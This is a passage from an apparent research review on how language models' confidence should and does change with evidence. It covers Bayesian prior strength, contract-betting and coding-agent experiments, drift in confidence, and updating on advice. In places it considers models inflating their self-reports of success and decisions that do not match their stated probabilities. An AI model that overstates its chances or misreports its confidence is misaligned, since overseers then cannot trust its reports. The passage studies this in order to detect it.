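In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next response, such as the second word. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

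## How confidence should change with evidence, and how it does

Feedback can help distinguish a wrong prior from a distorted report, because an agent's results should correct the prior but may not correct the distortion. To use feedback this way, an evaluator has to know how quickly the results should correct a wrong prior.

### The strength of a prior

We can measure a prior's strength in observations. If an agent expects a success rate of p, and this prior is worth n observations, its estimate after k successes in t trials should be (np + k)/(n + t). An 80% prior worth 8 observations counts as 6.4 successes in 8 imaginary trials. After 4 successes in 8 real trials, the estimate should be 10.4/16, or 65%. If the prior were worth 32 observations, the same trials should lower the estimate only to 74%.

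If the true rate is 50%, both agents start 30 points too high, and the expected gap after t trials is 30 × n/(n + t). After 32 trials, it is 6 points for the agent with the weaker prior and 15 for the other.

A small fall in confidence could come from a strong prior or from the agent inflating its report. Comparing lucky runs with unlucky ones helps distinguish the two. The last agent in the table has a correct prior of 50%, worth 8 observations, and adds 30 points to every report.

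| Agent | Report at the start | After 4 successes in 8 | After 2 in 8 | After 6 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 80% worth 8 observations | 80% | 65% | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Prior of 80% worth 32 observations | 80% | 74% | 69% | 79% |
| Prior of 50% worth 8, report inflated by 30 points | 80% | 80% | 67.5% | 92.5% |

The inflated reports still average 80% after eight trials, but they are 25 points higher after a lucky run than after an unlucky one, so the agent is clearly learning. If a very strong prior were keeping the average near 80%, the two runs would lead to almost the same report.

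The formula assumes that every result is equally informative. In Lemoine's model, agents who overrate themselves try harder. If trying harder makes results noisier, they rightly give those results little weight and learn more slowly than agents who underrate themselves. Average overconfidence can then last a long time, and it disappears completely only with unlimited data. Lemoine suggests this could explain why long-haul truck drivers who overestimate their weekly mileage correct themselves so slowly. An evaluator should therefore keep the tasks and the allowed effort the same throughout a test.

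### Nine contracts in a row

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how Llama, GPT and Claude models, all since superseded, learn from their own results. Each model first estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, even though the prompt warned that overrating itself could lead to a "very costly mistake". Most models had some ability to tell which tasks they would solve. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

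The researchers then offered the models contracts to solve some of these tasks, in sequences of nine. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Every model had solved or every model had failed each task used, apart from small changes for two newer models. The 512 sequences covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so the chance of success was 50% at every position.

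By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted the first eight would have succeeded on four of them on average, as in the example above. Yet GPT-4.1's predicted success rate hardly changed. To fall only 2 points from 80% after those results, a model would need a prior equivalent to 112 observations. A newly trained model has no record of its own results to justify such a strong prior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less overconfident, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered, which raised its profits. Every model's average prediction stayed above 50%.

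The models saw results only for contracts they accepted, so a cautious model had less to learn from. A prior of 80% worth 8 observations should fall to 65% if a model accepts all of the first eight contracts and succeeds in four, but only to 70% if it accepts four and succeeds in two. A model that is good at picking contracts will also see a success rate above 50%. Showing models what would have happened on the contracts they declined would remove both problems.

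The instructions also told models to treat a failure as a sign of overconfidence. A model might lower its reports because it had been told to, regardless of what it had learned about its chances of success. The same data could help check this, since the sequences include every pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that is learning its success rate should be much less confident after six failures in eight tasks than after two.

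### Do the reports express beliefs?

The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities. For each level of accumulated profit, Barkan and colleagues found the probability threshold that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. To maximize expected profit, a model should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. The models' thresholds were generally higher, which the researchers attribute to risk aversion. They conclude that the decisions were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, but that those probabilities were too high.

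This suggests that the reports are more than empty phrases, but it doesn't show that they express the estimates behind the decisions. Each model stated its probability before its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen a decision to match the number.

Consistent thresholds would also appear if a model systematically overstated its chances of success. Suppose a model accepts a contract only when its stated chance of success is at least 75%. It may be risk-averse and acting on that estimate, or it may be risk-neutral and acting on an estimate of 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results fit either explanation, because it learned to accept about the right number of contracts while its stated probabilities remained much too high.

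To separate these explanations, an evaluator could let the model choose between betting on solving the task and betting on a lottery with a known chance of winning, with the same prize for each, as Benoît, Dubra and Moore did with people. Risk aversion can't affect that choice, because the prize is the same either way. A model that claims a 75% chance of solving the task but prefers a 60% lottery isn't acting on its stated probability.

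A language model's decisions can conflict with its stated probabilities when researchers ask for them separately. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the chances of future events. They then showed the models a market's probabilities and asked them to bet. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs.

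Some of these bets may reflect confusion about markets. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event, but it might bet on the event because it thinks the event is likely. But most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin toss, so they understood the task at least partly. Given these results, the close match in Barkan and colleagues' experiment might not hold if the models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations.

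### When confidence drifts during a task

By the law of total expectation, an agent shouldn't expect its confidence to rise or fall on average as it works. If its confidence predictably rises, either the earlier reports were too low or the later ones are too high. Comparing both with the actual success rate shows which.

A wrong prior can cause some drift, but only toward the truth. Suppose an agent starts every task with confidence p, and its true success rate is q. Partway through, its confidence averages s on tasks it will solve and f on tasks it will fail. The agent expects an overall average of ps + (1 − p)f, which must equal p. The actual average is qs + (1 − q)f. Subtracting gives:

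Average fall in confidence = (p − q)(s − f)

This holds as long as the agent knows how often each sign of progress appears in tasks it solves and in tasks it fails. An overconfident agent's average confidence should then fall, but never below the true success rate. It should fall further if the agent's later reports separate successes from failures well.

For example, suppose an agent starts out 60% confident that it will solve each task, but it solves only half of them. Its tests of its code pass in 80% of the tasks it solves and 40% of those it fails. If it knows both pass rates, seeing the test results lowers its average confidence to 58%. If it instead believes that its tests pass in only 10% of the tasks it fails, its average confidence rises to 65%. Rising overconfidence therefore requires more than a wrong prior about success. The agent may be misreading signs of progress, or it may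 be increasingly inflating its reports.

Barkan and colleagues found this kind of rise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Models had up to 70 tool calls to solve each problem, and after every call they estimated their chance of eventual success. The models were told that they were being evaluated on the accuracy of these estimates, not on their ability to solve the problems. All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

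The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on those they failed. Their AUROC therefore improved at first, then fell below its starting value as confidence on the failed problems caught up. The models may have treated finding a plausible fix as stronger evidence than it was. This could be another kind of mismatch with their training, if plausible fixes usually worked on the problems they had trained on.

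Drift can also depend on where a belief starts. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. It regressed each change in belief during reasoning on the belief held before the change. For a rational reasoner the slope should be zero, because its current belief shouldn't predict which way that belief will change. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so beliefs that started high tended to rise relative to beliefs that started low.

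The average slope was 0.10 on opinions and 0.04 on forecasts. A slope of 0.10 means that if one belief starts 10 points higher than another, the gap grows by one point at each step. Random error in measuring the starting belief would push the slope below zero, so it can't explain these results. But another model inferred the beliefs from the text, and the wording of the reasoning may have gone from cautious to explicit without any change in belief. On forecasts, combinations with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, so the movement probably wasn't correcting beliefs that had started underconfident.

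If every belief rose by the same amount, the slope would be zero, so evaluators should also check the average change. The rising confidence in Prasad and Nguyen's debates fails this check.

Some agents come closer to passing this test. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, search the web to answer hard questions and state their confidence at each step. Compared with the average over the first 70% of a run, final confidence was 15 points higher when the answer was right and 6 points lower when it was wrong. About 40% of runs succeeded, so confidence rose by only about 2 or 3 points overall. This small average change doesn't show that the level of confidence was right.

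Halfway through a run, agents' confidence predicted success poorly, with an average AUROC of no more than 0.60, but by the end the average was 0.85. Li and colleagues explain that agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence in the current line predicts little about the final answer. So weak discrimination early in a task is not a distortion, although large swings in confidence at that stage would be.

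*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found that training could make even a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of the outcome. Using the results of their own attempts, the agents learned to predict at each step whether they would eventually succeed.

### Coding agents that expected to succeed

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied three models that have also since been superseded. One copy of a model attempted each of 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Other copies, which could read files but not run code, estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt.

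| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Estimate halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Estimate after reviewing the finished code | 73% | 77% | 61% |

The estimates fell toward the actual success rate, but the fall was far too large to be the correction of a prior suited to easier tasks. Such a prior could still explain why the estimates started too high. At each stage, average confidence on tasks that succeeded was within 5 points of average confidence on tasks that failed. For Opus 4.5, the formula above therefore allows a fall of roughly 0.31 × 5, or 1.6 points, but confidence fell by 41 points. For the other two models, it allows about 2 or 3 points, but confidence fell by 20 points in each.

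Opus 4.5's confidence also ended up 10 points below its success rate, which correcting a prior can't explain. With 100 tasks, that gap is only a little over two standard errors, so the size of the drop in confidence is stronger evidence.

Confidence then jumped back up once the code was finished. The copies reviewing finished code had different information from those watching the attempt, because they saw the code but not the work that led to it. But if a copy's prior fits the tasks, its average estimate over the same 100 tasks should match the success rate whatever information it has. The copies may have judged how good the work looked at the time, since code looks bad when it is half-finished and plausible when it is done.

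This would also help explain why reviewing finished code didn't improve discrimination. AUROC was 0.51 to 0.58 for those reviews, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made before work began, though the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model correctly identified the main risk in advance and estimated a 45% chance of success. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewing copy estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

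The drift in this study is in the opposite direction from that of the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. In their experiment, the agent doing the work rated its own chances, while in this study a separate copy rated them. The models, tasks and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear why the directions differ.

Kaddour and colleagues then told reviewers to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. The instruction could lower confidence by setting a more critical tone or by leading reviewers to real evidence, but only evidence should lower confidence more on code that fails than on code that works.

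GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 11 points on code that worked and 12 on code that didn't, so the request to look for bugs seems only to have lowered its overall level of confidence. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates gave much better calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01. Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 8 points on working code and 16 on broken code, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. These two reviewers may have found real problems, and the bug-hunting reviews did take nearly twice as many steps. But the difference between working and broken code wasn't statistically significant for either model.

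The researchers also checked whether self-preference could explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates were 23 points higher for its own code than for other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro's were 19 points higher for GPT-5.2-Codex's code than for its own. Estimates were too high regardless of which model had written the code.

### Advice for and against

To judge whether a model has updated by the right amount, an evaluator has to know how strong the evidence is. Pal and colleagues used the models' own estimates of its strength. They gave each model part of a patient's record and asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate what the second probability should have been. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the calculated probability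 and the one the model gave was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and between 33 and 50 points for the other models.

Such a gap shows that a model's numbers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong, and few people could say how likely a given set of blood measurements is. Comparing accuracy before and after the model sees the full record is simpler and more informative. Every model except GPT-4o predicted less accurately after seeing it. If a model has a suitable prior and interprets the evidence correctly, extra information can't worsen its expected Brier score.

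In their experiment on city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues avoid the problem by telling the model how strong the evidence is. After the model answered, they gave it another language model's answer and told it how often that adviser was right. They made up the adviser, so they could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The calculation also starts from the model's own initial confidence, so a wrong prior about cities doesn't count against it. Suppose a model is 80% confident, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model should multiply its odds by 3/7, which lowers its confidence to 63%. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%.

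The table shows how far final confidence in the first answer was above or below the correct level, in points.

| First answer | Advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| Visible | None | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Hidden | Agrees | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
| Visible | Agrees | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Hidden | Disagrees | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
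| Visible | Disagrees | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

Like Gemma 3 12B, the other two models became too confident when they could see their own answers. Simple copying doesn't explain this overconfidence. When the researchers replaced the correct answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, Gemma 3 12B changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its own answer in place.

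Disagreement had too large an effect. With the first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average when the adviser disagreed, but by only 1.095 times when the adviser agreed. The other two models showed a similar imbalance. GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points too low without advice, so disagreement explains only about half of its shortfall.

A model should switch to an adviser's answer only if its initial confidence is below the adviser's accuracy. But Gemma 3 12B usually switched unless its initial confidence was above about 77% for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 92% for one with 60% accuracy, and 96% for one with 70% accuracy. It therefore often gave up well-supported answers, even when the adviser was right only half the time.

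A model might reasonably doubt the adviser's stated accuracy. In the example, a drop 2.58 times too large after disagreement would take confidence from 80% to about 37%, which would be correct if the adviser were right 87% of the time. But agreement from such an adviser should then raise confidence from 80% to 97%. A rise 1.095 times the correct amount for the stated accuracy reaches only 91%.

A more complicated belief could explain both responses, namely that the adviser agrees with the model 91% of the time when the model is right and 35% of the time when it is wrong. The model might have learned from ordinary conversations that people object mainly when they have good reason to. But such an adviser would be right 86% of the time, whereas the prompt specified 70%.

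The drift test gives the same result. When a model is 80% confident, the expected rate of agreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy is 62%. If the model's confidence is 91% after agreement and 37% after disagreement, its average confidence after advice would be about 70%. Asking for advice would thus lower its confidence by about 10 points on average, and this drop is predictable before the advice arrives.

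The model gained confidence from seeing its own answer even without any advice, so no belief about the adviser can explain that gain. A general belief that visible answers are reliable can't explain it either, because the gain disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. Explaining both effects as rational updating would require assuming two separate false beliefs, one of which contradicts the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues instead suggest a drive for consistency with earlier choices and an oversensitivity to contradiction that may come from training on human preferences.

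The two effects can also cancel out, which hides them both. When Gemma 3 27B could see its answer and the adviser disagreed, its average confidence was within a point of the correct level. This condition is the closest to a user challenging a chatbot's answer, and an evaluator who tested only this condition would have found almost no average error.
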